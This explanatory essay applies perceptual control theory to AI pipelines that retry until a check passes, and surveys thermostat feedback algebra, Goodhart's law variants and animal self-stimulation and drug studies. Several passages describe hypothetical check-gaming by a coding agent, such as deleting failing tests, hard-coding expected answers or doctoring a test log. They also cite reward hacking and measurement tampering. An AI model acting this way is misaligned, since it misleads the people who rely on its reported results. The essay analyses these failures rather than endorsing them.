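# Perceptual control theory and the gaming of outcome checks by closed-loop AI pipelines

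## What are perceptual control theory, closed-loop AI pipelines and check-gaming?

Perceptual control theory (PCT) is a theory of behaviour that William T. Powers, an American trained in physics and electronics, developed from the 1950s onward. It holds that people and animals act to keep what they sense at the values they want, and that a thermostat works on the same principle. Powers wrote about living things, but programmers have since begun to build AI systems that check their own results and try again until the check passes. These systems are also feedback loops. If Powers was right that a loop regulates only its own readings, the choice of what these systems measure matters a good deal.

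Suppose a programmer gives an AI coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself) some invoicing software that rounds amounts wrongly. Three of the software's forty tests fail, and the programmer tells the agent to keep working until all the tests pass. Anthropic's Claude Code has a command, /goal, for this kind of run. An hour later, no tests fail and the run ends. The agent may have fixed the bug. But the run would also have ended with the software still rounding wrongly if the agent had deleted the three failing tests, added a line that returns the expected answer for only the three amounts they use, or made a change that happens to work for those amounts but not for others.

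### The parts of a loop

A thermostat shows all the parts of a control loop. Its thermometer turns the air temperature into a reading, which PCT calls the perceptual signal. The householder's setting, say 20 degrees, is the reference value. The thermostat compares the two, and the difference, called the error, drives the output, so the boiler fires when the reading is too low. Open windows, sunshine and a roomful of guests also change the temperature. These are disturbances, meaning any influences other than the system's own output. The quantity that stays near its reference value despite disturbances is the controlled variable. Loop gain is how strongly the system's output responds, around the whole loop, to a given error.

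The thermostat senses the room's temperature only through its thermometer. If a warm lamp is placed under the thermometer, the reading will stay at 20 degrees while the far corner of the room goes cold.

Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960), in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, divided the loop in much the same way. One function handles the input, one subtracts the incoming signal from the reference, and one produces the output, while the environment carries the effects of the output back to the input. They wrote that a feedback system reacts only to the signals its input function delivers, not to its actual effects on its surroundings. Their model also arranges loops in a hierarchy, where a higher loop does not move muscles directly but sets the reference value, or goal, for the loop below.

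### Powers and his small following

Powers (1926–2013) came to psychology from physics and electronics. In *About William T. (Bill) Powers*, a 2006 autobiographical sketch, he recalled learning to repair servomechanisms (devices that correct themselves by feedback) in the US Navy and taking a degree in physics and mathematics in 1950. He then designed electronic equipment for hospitals in Chicago, in a job that supposedly left half his time free for modelling behaviour. After the 1960 paper, McFarland, a clinical psychologist, advised him to leave the project to people with doctorates. Powers began a doctorate in psychology but left after a year, when the faculty rejected his proposed thesis on control by rats. He wrote his main book in his spare time while building instruments for an observatory.

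That book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), states its thesis in its title. Powers opposed behaviourism, which explained behaviour as a response to external stimuli. He proposed that an organism varies its actions, often a great deal, to keep its perceptions steady. He wrote in the preface that the model nowhere predicts how a given person will react to a given event, and he described it as nearly devoid of specific behavioural content. It gives the form of a control system, but others have to find out what any particular creature controls.

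The reception was mixed at first and then mostly quiet. The behaviourist William Baum replied in *Science* in 1973 that Powers had attacked an outdated version of behaviourism, and that behaviourists already treated behaviour and its consequences as a feedback system. Reviewing the book in the same journal, Lindsay (1974), "Behaving Man", placed it alongside Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* and thought its lower levels of control, those for muscle tension, posture and movement, could perhaps stand by themselves. Lindsay found the theory much less credible from about the sixth of its nine levels, and thought its account of learning was nearly empty. In 1989 Powers complained in the preface to his collected papers, *Living Control Systems*, that he had been writing the same article for nearly thirty years.

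His followers are more hopeful. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, point to tracking experiments in which people used a joystick to hold a cursor steady against random pushes from a computer. Hand movements correlated weakly with the cursor's position and strongly with the pushes, as expected if people were cancelling the disturbances. They also list work on animals, brains and social groups. Wilson (2016), in *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory*, reviewed much the same literature and saw "just a handful of people doing PCT work". He comes from a rival school, ecological psychology, so his view calls for some caution, but *Book Review* (2017), an outsider's essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the same estimate. Powers's indirect influence was wider. According to *Active Inference in Psychology and Psychiatry* (2024), he heavily influenced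 Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, who brought a control theory of self-regulation into psychology in the 1980s. Work on perceptual control theory continues. *Living Control Systems* (2025), which shares its main title with Powers's collection, applies the theory to honeybees, and IAPCT (2026), the theory's own association, lists its 36th conference for this October in York.

How much should any of this worry someone who wants to use the theory on software? Less than one might think. The doubts of Lindsay and of the *Book Review* essay fall mainly on the upper levels, where a person supposedly controls for honesty or for communism, and where it is hard to say what would count against the claim. If taking away a revolutionary's pen does not make him do something else revolutionary, a defender can always reply that he was controlling for status all along. Wilson's main complaint is related: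 the theory has no account of what information a creature really uses, so a modeller can build in the wrong variable and still fit some of the data. But he accepts that behaviour is closed-loop control. With the coding agent, somebody wrote down the condition that ends the run, and anyone can read it. (What the language model inside the agent responds to is another matter, and there Wilson's complaint comes back.)

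### Pipelines and their checks

A closed-loop pipeline is an automated system of AI components that acts, checks the result and replans until the check passes or it reaches a limit on time, money or attempts. It may be a single agent with a test suite, or an orchestrator that divides the work among several subagents. The outcome check, or verifier, is whatever test, score or judge determines whether the pipeline stops.

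The parts of the thermostat correspond fairly naturally to parts of the pipeline. The outcome check is the sensor, its verdict is the perceptual signal, and "pass" is the reference value. The agent's edits and commands are the output. A disturbance could be a software library that changes during the job.

The likeness between pipelines and control systems is weaker in two places. First, a thermostat runs continuously, so if a draught skews its reading for a minute, it corrects itself in the next. A pipeline commonly stops at the first pass, so one mistaken verdict is enough to let bad work through. Second, Powers and colleagues required that a control system's response to any error should tend to shrink the error. A failing test shows an agent that something is wrong but often gives little indication of what to do, and a pipeline that simply discards each failure and draws again at random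 is sifting outputs rather than correcting them. One open question is whether sifting and correcting lead to the same trouble.

A false pass is an output that the outcome check accepts although it does not achieve the purpose, like the invoicing software that still rounds wrongly. Check-gaming means getting the check to pass without achieving the purpose, by any route. It does not require intent, despite the word "gaming", so it includes both deleting the tests and making a change that happens to work for three test amounts.

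### Goodhart's law and its relatives

Several older terms describe parts of the same problem, and people often use them interchangeably. The broadest is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary management that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. For example, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India supposedly led people to breed cobras, so the count of dead snakes was no longer a guide to the number of live ones.

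Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relation between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. Their basic set-up happens to be a pass mark. A regulator who cannot observe the goal directly lets through every state of affairs whose score on the proxy clears a threshold. They then separate four mechanisms:

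- Regressional: the score is the goal plus some noise, so whatever clears the threshold is partly good and partly lucky. No inexact measure escapes this.
- Extremal: only unusual cases clear the threshold, and among unusual cases the old relation between score and goal may not hold.
- Causal: the regulator intervenes in a way that breaks the relation. A teacher who alters the grades raises the grades and teaches nobody anything.
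- Adversarial: somebody else, with other goals, exploits the regulator's choice of measure, as the cobra breeders did.

This sorting is more useful here than the law itself. The regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so in principle they can arise in a pipeline that only retries, while altering the grades requires access to them. Goodhart's law therefore applies both to an agent that deletes its tests and to one that gets lucky, and is no guide to which of them to expect.

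Reward hacking, a term from machine learning, means earning a high reward or score in a way that defeats its purpose. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent trained to collect points in a boat-racing game. The agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and did not finish the race. The score was accurate, but the designers had rewarded collecting points rather than finishing the race.

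Measurement tampering, as Fabien Roger and colleagues use the term in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), is when an AI system manipulates measurements to create the appearance of a good result. An agent that overwrites the log of a test run to read "40 passed" would be tampering in this sense.

Wireheading means acting directly on one's own reward or sensor signal instead of on what the signal normally measures. The name goes back to laboratory rats that pressed a lever to send current through electrodes in their own brains. Wireheading alters a signal that drives one's own behavior, whereas measurement tampering, such as doctoring a log, deceives the people who rely on the measurement. In a closed-loop pipeline the same act can be both, because the verdict that people read afterwards is often the one that stops the pipeline.

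### When no component wants anything

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with a goal of its own, as much of the worry about machines seizing control of their own reward assumes. He proposed comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task with bounded resources, such as translating, writing code or designing tests. A translation service, for example, has no goal that depends on what happens after the translation.

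The coding agent's job can run on services like these. One component proposes a change, another writes it, and a third runs the tests. A short, ordinary script sends any failures back to the first component and stops when there are none. Each component does only its own task and has no goal for the whole pipeline, and the script is too simple to have goals at all. The pipeline still pushes towards a passing check, because it keeps only changes that pass.

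PCT is some help here because it locates purpose in how a system's parts are arranged. Powers thought a mechanism could have inner purposes in the full human sense, and he offered the control loop as evidence. In his view, a system has the purpose of keeping a perception at its reference value if it acts to keep it there against disturbances. Even readers who think this attributes far too much to thermostats can accept the practical point that looking for a motive inside each component will not reveal what the whole system acts to bring about.

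The question is whether automated pipelines that retry and replan until a check passes will come to satisfy the check instead of its purpose. One answer is that gaming follows from the loop itself, because the loop regulates only the verdict, no check matches its purpose perfectly, and a pipeline that persists long enough will eventually find the mismatch. The other answer is that the loop only creates pressure to pass, and that gaming needs further conditions, such as a check the pipeline can access, false passes that are easier to get than real ones, or earlier training that rewarded passing by any means.

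The thermostat supports the second answer. Thermostats have run heating systems for more than a century without heating their own sensors directly. A thermostat can only switch the boiler, and in an ordinary house the boiler's heat reaches the thermometer through the air in the room, so the thermostat can't warm its sensor without warming the room. A coding agent can do more, and in many set-ups it can write to the folder that contains the tests.

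## Does a feedback system control the world or its sensor?

A feedback system controls the reading from its sensor, and it controls the world only as far as the reading follows the world. If a lamp warms a thermostat's thermometer, for example, the thermostat will hold the room at the wrong temperature. Simple algebra shows that the better a thermostat is at holding a temperature, the more of its thermometer's error ends up in the room's temperature.

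### Two equations

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, treated an organism as nothing more than a link between two physical quantities, one that it senses and one that it affects. He wrote one equation for the organism and one for its surroundings:

output = f(input)

input = g(output) + h(disturbance)

Here f stands for whatever the organism does with what it senses. The function g is the physical path by which its actions affect what it senses, and h is the path by which everything else does. For someone driving in a crosswind, the input is the car's position in the lane as the driver sees it. The output is the angle of the steering wheel, and g includes the steering gear, the tyres and the road.

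Both equations hold at once, because the driver is steering while the view is changing, so Powers solved them as a pair. (He assumed that the system settles quickly enough to ignore what happens on the way.) The solution depends on the loop gain, which he wrote as UV. U is the change in output for each unit of change in input, and V is the change in input for each unit of change in output. If g is zero there is no feedback, and the old picture of a stimulus causing a response is correct. With a positive loop gain the organism's actions add to the disturbance, and from a gain of 1 upwards the system runs away. With a negative loop gain its actions oppose the disturbance, and the input moves from its undisturbed value by only

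h(disturbance) / (1 − UV)

In Powers's tracking experiments, people used a stick to hold a cursor still on a screen. He estimated a loop gain of −30 or stronger. At a gain of −30, about 3% (1/31) of each push moved the cursor, and the person's hand cancelled the rest.

As the gain increases, the input hardly moves, while the output changes as needed to hold the input steady. Powers concluded that "control systems control what they sense". Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* gives the result in a more modern form, with separate symbols for the perceptual signal p and the reference value r. In a loop that works properly, p ≈ r. One of his examples is a pilot, who controls the pitch, roll and yaw that the cockpit instruments display. In PCT's terms, the aircraft's actual behavior is a side effect of that control, though Marken grants that it can be extremely important to know about.

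Powers's equations contain no separate term for a faulty sensor. A lamp under a thermometer is just another disturbance to the input, and the loop cancels it. Working out what happens to the room requires separate variables for the room's temperature and the thermometer's reading.

### A lamp under the thermometer

Let T be the temperature of the room, o the warmth that the heater adds, and d the temperature the room would have without heating. The thermometer's reading p is the room's temperature plus an error b. The heater's output is proportional to the gap between the setting r and the reading, and the gain G fixes the proportion:

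T = o + d

p = T + b

o = G(r − p)

Putting the three together gives

T = (G(r − b) + d) / (1 + G)

Suppose a thermostat with a gain of 100 and an accurate thermometer is set to 20 degrees on a day when the unheated room would be at zero. The room settles at 19.80 degrees, slightly below the setting, because the heater in this simple kind of system only stays on when there is some error. If d, the temperature of the unheated room, drops to −5, the room cools to 19.75, so 5 degrees of extra cold outside lower the temperature inside by about 0.05. If instead, on the milder day, a lamp under the thermometer makes it read 3 degrees too high, the room drops to 16.83, a fall of 2.97.

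The reading, meanwhile, has gone from 19.80 to 19.83. The loop has cancelled the lamp's effect on the reading, just as it cancelled the weather's, but it could remove the 3 false degrees only by making the room about 3 degrees colder.

A more powerful thermostat doesn't help. It protects the room better from the weather and worse from the lamp:

| Gain | Change in the room when d falls by 5 degrees | Change in the room when the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high |
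|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.50 | −1.50 |
| 10 | −0.45 | −2.73 |
| 100 | −0.05 | −2.97 |
| 1,000 | −0.005 | −2.997 |

The thermostat with a gain of 1 controls the room temperature very poorly, leaving it at 10 degrees even on the milder day. But the lamp lowers the room temperature by only half of the 3 degrees.

Control engineers express this trade-off as two shares that add up to one at any gain G, so they can't both be small. The share of a disturbance that gets through to the room is 1/(1 + G), called the sensitivity. The share of the sensor's error that gets through is G/(1 + G), called the complementary sensitivity. In Powers's own solution, the share of a disturbance that reaches the input and the share that the output cancels also add up to one.

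The identity applies separately to slow and fast changes, which gives designers some freedom. Weather changes slowly and much of the noise in a sensor is fast, so a designer can give the loop a high gain for slow changes and a low gain for fast ones. The heater then compensates for the weather and ignores the fast noise. This does not help with a constant sensor bias, because the loop responds to it as it does to slow changes. Many real controllers also add up past errors and keep adjusting until the measured error is zero, which would leave the room wrong by the full 3 degrees. The gaps in an AI pipeline's outcome check can also be constant, since a test suite that omits a case omits it on every run.

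The same is true of an automated pipeline that acts in turns, checking, then changing something, then checking again. If the thermostat in the example worked this way, it would start from a reading of zero and call for 2,000 degrees of heat. At the next reading it would call for 198,000 degrees of cooling, and the swings would keep growing without limit. Powers's remedy for such loops was to let the output move only a fraction of the way towards each newly calculated value. With a fraction of 1/101, the thermostat reaches 19.80 degrees in a single step, and with anything above 2/101 it never settles. The fraction affects whether and how fast the room settles, but not the temperature it settles at. With the lamp in place, the room still ends up at 16.83 degrees.

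The analogy with pipelines has limits, though. A pass/fail check has no obvious gain, and allowing more attempts or using a more capable model is at best roughly equivalent to raising it. The error in a room controlled by a thermostat is also limited by the error in the thermometer. A thermometer accurate to half a degree will keep the room within about half a degree of its target, however high the gain. Test suites provide no such limit, because software can pass every test and still be wildly wrong on an untested case.

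In all these calculations, someone else put the lamp there. The algebra shows how a loop passes on an error that its sensor already has, but it gives no reason to think that a thermostat would act to cause such an error.

### The protected input

Powers argued that a control system controls only its input. Its builder therefore has to make that input depend strictly on the effect the user wants and, in Powers's words, "to protect the input from all other influences". An electrician does this by mounting a thermostat on an inside wall, away from radiators, lamps and direct sun. When this works, the room behaves as if the thermostat controlled it directly, and Powers thought this was why engineers habitually said that control systems control their output.

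Powers returned to the point in a conference paper. *The Dispute Over Control Theory* (Powers, 1993) describes a boiler attendant whose boss wants the steam pressure "nailed at 300 pounds per square inch". The attendant cannot see what disturbs the pressure, which might be a machine turned on in another building or poorer fuel than usual, but only has to watch the gauge and adjust the burner. Powers told the story to show how little a controller needs to know. It also shows that the boss is relying on the gauge being accurate. If the gauge reads 20 pounds too high, the boiler will run at 280, and a more conscientious attendant will only keep it closer to 280.

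Powers's condition applies only to artificial systems. In his view, an animal has no user outside the loop, and its senses carry every consequence of its actions that could matter to it as a control system. It therefore has no further purpose that its perceptions could fail to reflect. A biologist might reply that natural selection supplies one, since an animal that feels well fed can still starve. AI pipelines are artificial in Powers's sense, because someone outside the loop wants working software and the loop receives only the check's verdict.

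### How to find out what a system controls

Watching a system act is a poor way to learn what it controls. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a half-minute video of two pens moving on a whiteboard, joined by rubber bands with a knot in the middle. One person moved a pen freely. The other was told to keep the knot over a dot, which required roughly opposite movements. None of the 102 people in the first study worked out the instructions. Many thought the second person was copying the first, or drawing something. In a later study, 40 people were told to watch the knot as closely as possible, and only five of them worked out the instructions.

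PCT's remedy is a procedure called the test for the controlled variable. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, explains it with a beaver that may, or may not, be building its dam to silence the sound of running water. The test goes as follows:

1. Guess at a variable that the animal might be controlling, in this case the noise of the water.
2. Find a disturbance that ought to change the variable if the animal does nothing about it. A loudspeaker playing the sound of water near the beaver would do.
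3. Apply the disturbance and measure the variable. If the noise goes up as expected, the guess is wrong. If it hardly goes up, perhaps because the beaver has piled material around the loudspeaker, the guess may be right.
4. Repeat with other disturbances until everything that should affect the variable has turned out to have little effect on it. Even then the conclusion is tentative.
5. Check that the animal has to sense the variable in order to control it. Powers insisted on this step, and the simplest way to carry it out is to block the animal's view of the variable and see whether control fails.

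Marken notes that nobody has systematically run the test on dam building, though observations suggest that beavers may control the noise. In the test, the experimenter changes something and looks for the lack of an effect in one individual at a time, whereas most psychologists look for an effect, usually on the average of a group.

Powers ran a version of the test on people in 1978. His subjects saw four cursors side by side, each under its own random disturbance, and had a single handle that moved all four. Each person chose one cursor and held it steady. To identify it, Powers compared how much each cursor wandered with how much it should have wandered, given the disturbances and the handle movements. His measure was zero for an uncontrolled cursor and negative for a stabilised one. Controlled cursors typically scored between −4 and −9, and the others scored close to zero over ten-minute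 runs. He then covered the controlled cursor with cardboard, and control of it stopped, while covering the other cursors made no difference.

Testing what a system controls requires the right disturbance. Suppose someone guesses that a thermostat controls the temperature of the room. Opening a window or inviting in a crowd of guests seems to support the guess, because the room stays near 20 degrees both times. But windows and guests change the room and the thermometer together, so they can't separate this guess from the rival one, that the thermostat controls its thermometer's reading. The lamp can separate them because it leaves the reading unchanged while the room gets nearly 3 degrees colder. A tester who never tries anything like the lamp will go on believing that the system controls the world, and nothing in ordinary conditions will reveal the mistake. For AI agents, the equivalent of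 the lamp is a case where an agent can pass the check without achieving the check's purpose.

### How well the theory fits people

Most of the quantitative evidence for PCT comes from tracking tasks like those that Mansell and Carey cite. In Powers's basic version, people held the cursor within about 2% of the screen's full scale. Their hand movements typically correlated above 0.99 with the computer's random pushes, which they could not see, but below 0.1 with the visible cursor. An experimenter relying on correlations would dismiss the cursor as irrelevant, although the pushes could have affected the person only through it. Powers described the experiments in general terms and did not give the number of subjects, so the figures are better as a demonstration than as an estimate of how people in general perform.

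In one variation, Powers changed the link between the handle and the cursor from a straight line to a mild curve. People kept the cursor as steady as before, most without noticing the change, and the relation between push and hand movement changed to match the new link. An observer might have attributed that relation to the person, although it came from the apparatus. Powers called this the behavioural illusion. If something similar holds for AI pipelines, what a pipeline does to pass a check may depend as much on which ways of passing are available as on the model inside it.

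Parker, Tyson and colleagues ran a more careful study, *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* (2017), in which twenty adults used a joystick to follow a moving target in one-minute runs. The researchers fitted a control loop with four adjustable numbers to each person's first 15 runs, then used it to predict the same person's movements against new targets. A week later, the predictions were off by an average of 1.82% of the target's range. Predictions from the loops fitted to the other participants were off by 1.91%.

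The loop predicts well, but mostly it predicts what any practised person would do. Parker and colleagues concede that the difference between individuals was small, and attribute it to everyone arriving at much the same best strategy. They had also set the difficulty so that each person could keep the cursor within 3% of the target, so a prediction that the cursor would be where the target was would have been off by only about 3%. The loop's error of 1.82% is better than that, but less impressive than it first appears. The researchers also say that performance was near its ceiling, that the task had one dimension, and that other kinds of model might do as well or better.

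Willett and colleagues came closer to testing whether a person controls the world or a perception of it. They built a computer model of the person with the rubber band, whose only goal was to control the position of the knot, and found a correlation of 0.98 between its pen movements and the real ones. To their surprise, the model fitted best when its target was some way to one side of the dot. Moving the target to the dot raised the typical error from 3% to 7% of the range of movement. They attribute this to parallax, because the person was looking at the board from an angle and the knot seemed to be over the dot when it was really off to the side. If so, this is a human version of the lamp, with the perceived position correct and the actual position wrong. But the evidence is one person in one short video. They inferred the parallax from the best-fitting values, and a slightly careless volunteer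 could have produced similar data. They also describe the offset as above the dot in one sentence and below it in another.

### Objections to PCT as psychology

Some of the criticism does not affect the thermostat example. Since the 1940s a separate school, which Marken calls manual control theory, has used the same mathematics to study pilots and other operators. The disagreement is largely about where to place the reference value, which is inside the person in PCT and in the environment, as the task, in manual control theory. Powers admitted that for someone trying to keep aeroplanes from hitting the ground, the difference amounts to a few wrong labels with no practical consequences. The arithmetic of the lamp follows from negative feedback under either set of labels, so it would hold even if PCT turned out to be quite wrong about people.

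A common complaint is that PCT can accommodate almost anything. According to the entry on the theory at LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, PCT does little to narrow down the possible minds one could build from it. The entry also links to comments that attribute one set of good results to parameter fitting. It is a weak source because it summarizes other people's forum posts, but the worry is fair. Parker and colleagues' study answers part of it. Their loops predicted new runs about as well as the runs used to fit the parameters, which would not happen if the models had merely fitted noise. Powers argued that any specific model can be refuted, because each of its levels controls something other people can observe, which must resist disturbance as the model predicts. This test works for cursors and knots, but less well for higher-level variables such as honesty.

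Marken, an advocate of PCT, suggests that psychologists ignored the theory because testing it would have meant giving up their usual methods. He adds that Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, called the manuscript of Powers's 1973 book the most exciting he had read in some time. Powers blamed misunderstanding. His complaint that critics had misread the engineers' diagrams has some merit, because the arrow labelled "input" in the standard diagram is the reference value, which a psychologist would naturally take for a stimulus. But supporters of any neglected theory, good or bad, could offer this sort of explanation.

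The most important objection for AI concerns models and learning. People use models of the world to anticipate events, and they revise those models when they fail. Critics cited in the LessWrong entry could find no clear place in PCT for such models, for prior beliefs, or for the way evidence changes them. PCT's reply, illustrated by the boiler attendant, is that a system that planned its actions in advance would need information about every possible cause of trouble, whereas a feedback loop needs only the net result on the gauge. This is a good reply for steam pressure, where the gauge is always in view and turning up the burner always helps, but it is weaker for tasks that require working out what to try next. Powers's account of learning was reorganisation, the process by which creatures acquire new control systems and alter old ones. In 1993 he was still leaving it to future work, and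 he described a working model with many levels as "only a distant prospect".

A thermostat works without a model of its own thermometer and without learning, and the basic loop describes it completely. A coding agent can often read its own tests, work out what would satisfy them and try it, and earlier training has shaped what it is likely to try. The two equations describe neither the agent's reasoning about its tests nor the effect of its training.

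## When do animals act on their own sensors, and what usually stops them?

Animals act on their own sensors when they have a way to reach them. In the wild they seldom have one, and the usual way for an animal to feel fed is to eat. But a rat, unlike a thermostat, can learn to press a lever that sends current into its own brain, and people learn to take drugs that change the brain's reward signals.

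Here, an animal hacks its sensor when it produces a signal that normally indicates a useful state but doesn't produce the state itself. A state is useful if it helps the animal survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction take the place of an outside user, which Powers thought an animal lacks.

### The rat and the lever

The best-known case began in Montreal, when James Olds happened to notice that a rat kept returning to the spot in an open enclosure where it had received current through an electrode in its brain. He and Peter Milner quickly built an apparatus that let the rat switch on the current itself, and the rat worked hard and persistently for it. Olds and Milner reported the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). According to a later review, *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, X-rays suggested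 that the electrode's tip was in or near the septal area, towards the middle of the brain, but nobody definitively verified its position.

Olds put the pedal where a rat would step on it when looking out of the box's only opening. Even without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour, then five times an hour or less. With the current on, they pressed 200 times an hour or more. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption based on Olds's 1956 article, gives extremes of 5,000 presses an hour and sessions of 24 hours without rest. The rate depends heavily on the electrode's position. Rats pressed especially vigorously for current in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. Bursten and Delgado (1958), in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey*, reported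 the effect in monkeys too.

The review *Dopamine and Beyond* notes that rats will pursue this stimulation in preference to food and water. In a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, hungry rats had one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for current, and some pressed for current to the point of starvation. The design forced this choice, however, and a rat that could also eat at other times would have had much less to give up.

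Olds called these regions "pleasure centres", and the name is still disputed. Pressing shows that the current makes a rat repeat what it has just done, not that the rat enjoys it. Warren Roberts found that cats learned to escape current in some parts of the hypothalamus but never to avoid it, and he suggested that its onset might be rewarding and its continuation unpleasant. Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein (1991) used current that made rats eat, then watched their faces as they tasted sugar. The rats ate more but showed no more signs of liking the taste. The more recent *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus* reports that rats licked an empty bottle to switch on cells in the amygdala. The same stimulation made them drink more water when they were not thirsty.

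In perceptual control theory, a loop that has brought a signal to its reference value should stop acting. A rat that presses a lever for 24 hours to stimulate its own brain does not seem to have reached that value. Recent stimulation makes rats work harder for the next burst, whereas a meal usually makes the next one less attractive. The current may therefore act on brain systems for learning or wanting, downstream of any sensor of need. If so, the most famous case of an animal acting on its own sensor is a rather poor example of control.

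### Cocaine and the regulated signal

Drugs are a clearer example. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, rises when an animal gets food it did not expect. Cocaine also raises it, even when the animal has eaten nothing.

In *Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (2004), David Redish modelled how addictive drugs affect learning. In his model, dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. As the animal learns to expect a food, this difference shrinks to zero and the animal's estimate of the food's value stops changing. A drug adds a rise in dopamine that no expectation can cancel, so each dose registers as better than expected and the animal's estimate of the drug's value keeps rising.

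Rats that can press a lever to inject themselves with cocaine also seem to regulate something. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) describes how a rat starts a session with a burst of presses, then settles to a steady rate. If each press delivers a bigger dose, the rat presses less often and its total intake hardly changes. The rat also presses less after treatments that strengthen dopamine signalling in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and more after treatments that weaken it.

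This looks much like Powers's test for the controlled variable. Experimenters disturb the dose or the signal, and the rat acts to oppose the disturbance. The controlled variable is probably the dopamine level or dopamine's effect on the cells that receive it. The rat can keep this variable high by pressing a lever for an intravenous drug, while going without the food or water that would ordinarily raise it.

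### Two accounts of how need drives learning

Powers's explanation of why an animal would learn to do this starts from intrinsic variables, which are measures of the organism's own state, such as its temperature or its supply of nutrients. Their reference values are inherited. When a variable is off its reference value, the resulting intrinsic error drives reorganisation, which randomly alters connections in the brain for as long as the error lasts. Powers stressed that the reorganising system was not intelligent and was not directed towards any particular arrangement of the brain. A hungry infant's brain, for example, keeps changing until some arrangement gets the infant fed.

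The reorganising system can detect the body's state only through its own signals, so a drug that suppresses the error signal would end the search early and leave the drug-taking in place. Powers did not apply his idea to drugs in this way, but the implication is fairly direct.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, also start from bodily variables with set points, but they say how much each action should gain from its result. They define an animal's drive as its distance from all its set points taken together:

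D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ might be the level of glucose and h₁* its set point, H is the whole list of levels, and n and m fix how steeply the drive rises with a shortfall. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. If K is what the outcome adds to each level,

reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose only glucose matters, n is 4 and m is 2, so the drive is the square of the shortfall. An animal 10 units short has a drive of 100. Food worth 4 units reduces the shortfall to 6 and the drive to 36, for a reward of 64. A second helping reduces the drive to 4, so its reward is only 32.

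But digestion is slow, and an animal that waited for it would have trouble telling which action had helped. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain estimates K from taste and smell and computes the reward from that estimate, while the body changes by the true K. Saccharin has no calories, but if it tastes like 4 units, the first sip produces a reward of 64. The shortfall is still 10, so the second sip produces the same reward, as does each later sip while the estimate stays wrong.

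Keramati and colleagues add a moving set point for cocaine. Each dose raises it slightly, and abstinence lets it fall. The more it has risen, the more cocaine the animal needs to reach it. They used this to explain an experiment in which rats with one hour of access a day kept their intake low and steady, while rats with six hours increased theirs over several days to a level 200% greater. In the model, 23 hours without the drug are enough to undo one hour's rise, but 18 hours are too few to undo six hours' rise.

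Keramati and colleagues also predicted that rats with higher set points would start working for cocaine at smaller doses and reach higher maximum rates of pressing, and data from 17 rats showed this relation. They also predicted a brief burst of pressing when the dose suddenly drops, because each rat waits for its cocaine level to fall as far as usual and then needs more than one press to restore it. In 21 rats whose dose fell from 1 to 0.125 milligrams, the first two gaps between doses were shorter than later ones, as predicted. Earlier models, in which a rat presses whenever the level drops below a threshold, predict no burst.

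The second test is good, though animals often respond in bursts when any reward shrinks, and frustration might also explain it. A bigger weakness is that nobody measured the set point directly. The modellers inferred it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Newer evidence also weighs against a simple tolerance explanation. In a 2025 preprint, *Incentive Salience, not Psychomotor Sensitization or Tolerance, Drives Escalation of Cocaine Self-Administration*, Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues found that differences between rats in tolerance had no effect on how much cocaine they took. They attribute the escalation to incentive salience, the pull that a reward and its cues exert. They measured tolerance to the drug's effects on movement, so a rising set point for dopamine could still be involved, but that idea now has less support.

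Powers and Keramati would probably disagree about a heavy user who is also hungry and ill. In Powers's account, hunger and illness are intrinsic errors too, so reorganisation should continue and might eventually break the habit by chance. In Keramati's cocaine model, the raised set point makes each dose more rewarding and the habit harder to break. In one experiment, pairing cocaine with electric shocks suppressed pressing in all the rats. After the shocks ended, rats with a history of long access to cocaine returned to their old rate within 45 minutes, while those with short access were still pressing less than before three sessions later. This fits the cocaine model better, but Powers never made his account precise enough to predict how long reorganisation should take.

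### Sweeteners in people

Non-nutritive sweeteners such as saccharin and sucralose are a much milder case. They trigger the tongue's sweetness receptors but supply almost no energy. If people regulated their eating by sweetness alone, those who switched to diet drinks would feel fed and keep losing weight. They would lose nothing if their bodies detected the missing energy perfectly, because they would eat it back.

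In a review for the World Health Organization, Magali Rios-Leyvraz and Jason Montez (2022) found that people assigned to use sweeteners in randomised trials ended up about 0.7 kilograms lighter on average than those who were not. However, most of the trials were short, and many compared sweeteners with sugar. Longer observational studies found more obesity among people who used more sweeteners. This is weak evidence that the sweeteners caused it, because people who are gaining weight have a reason to choose diet drinks.

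In the cleanest trial, Janne de Ruyter and colleagues (2012) gave 641 Dutch children one small can a day of either a sugared drink or a sugar-free sweetened one, without telling them which. Over 18 months, the children on sugar gained 7.37 kilograms on average and the others gained 6.35. Both groups were bound to gain weight because the children were growing. Removing the sugar made a real but modest difference, far smaller than the runaway error that would occur if the body relied on taste alone.

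### Protections or by-products?

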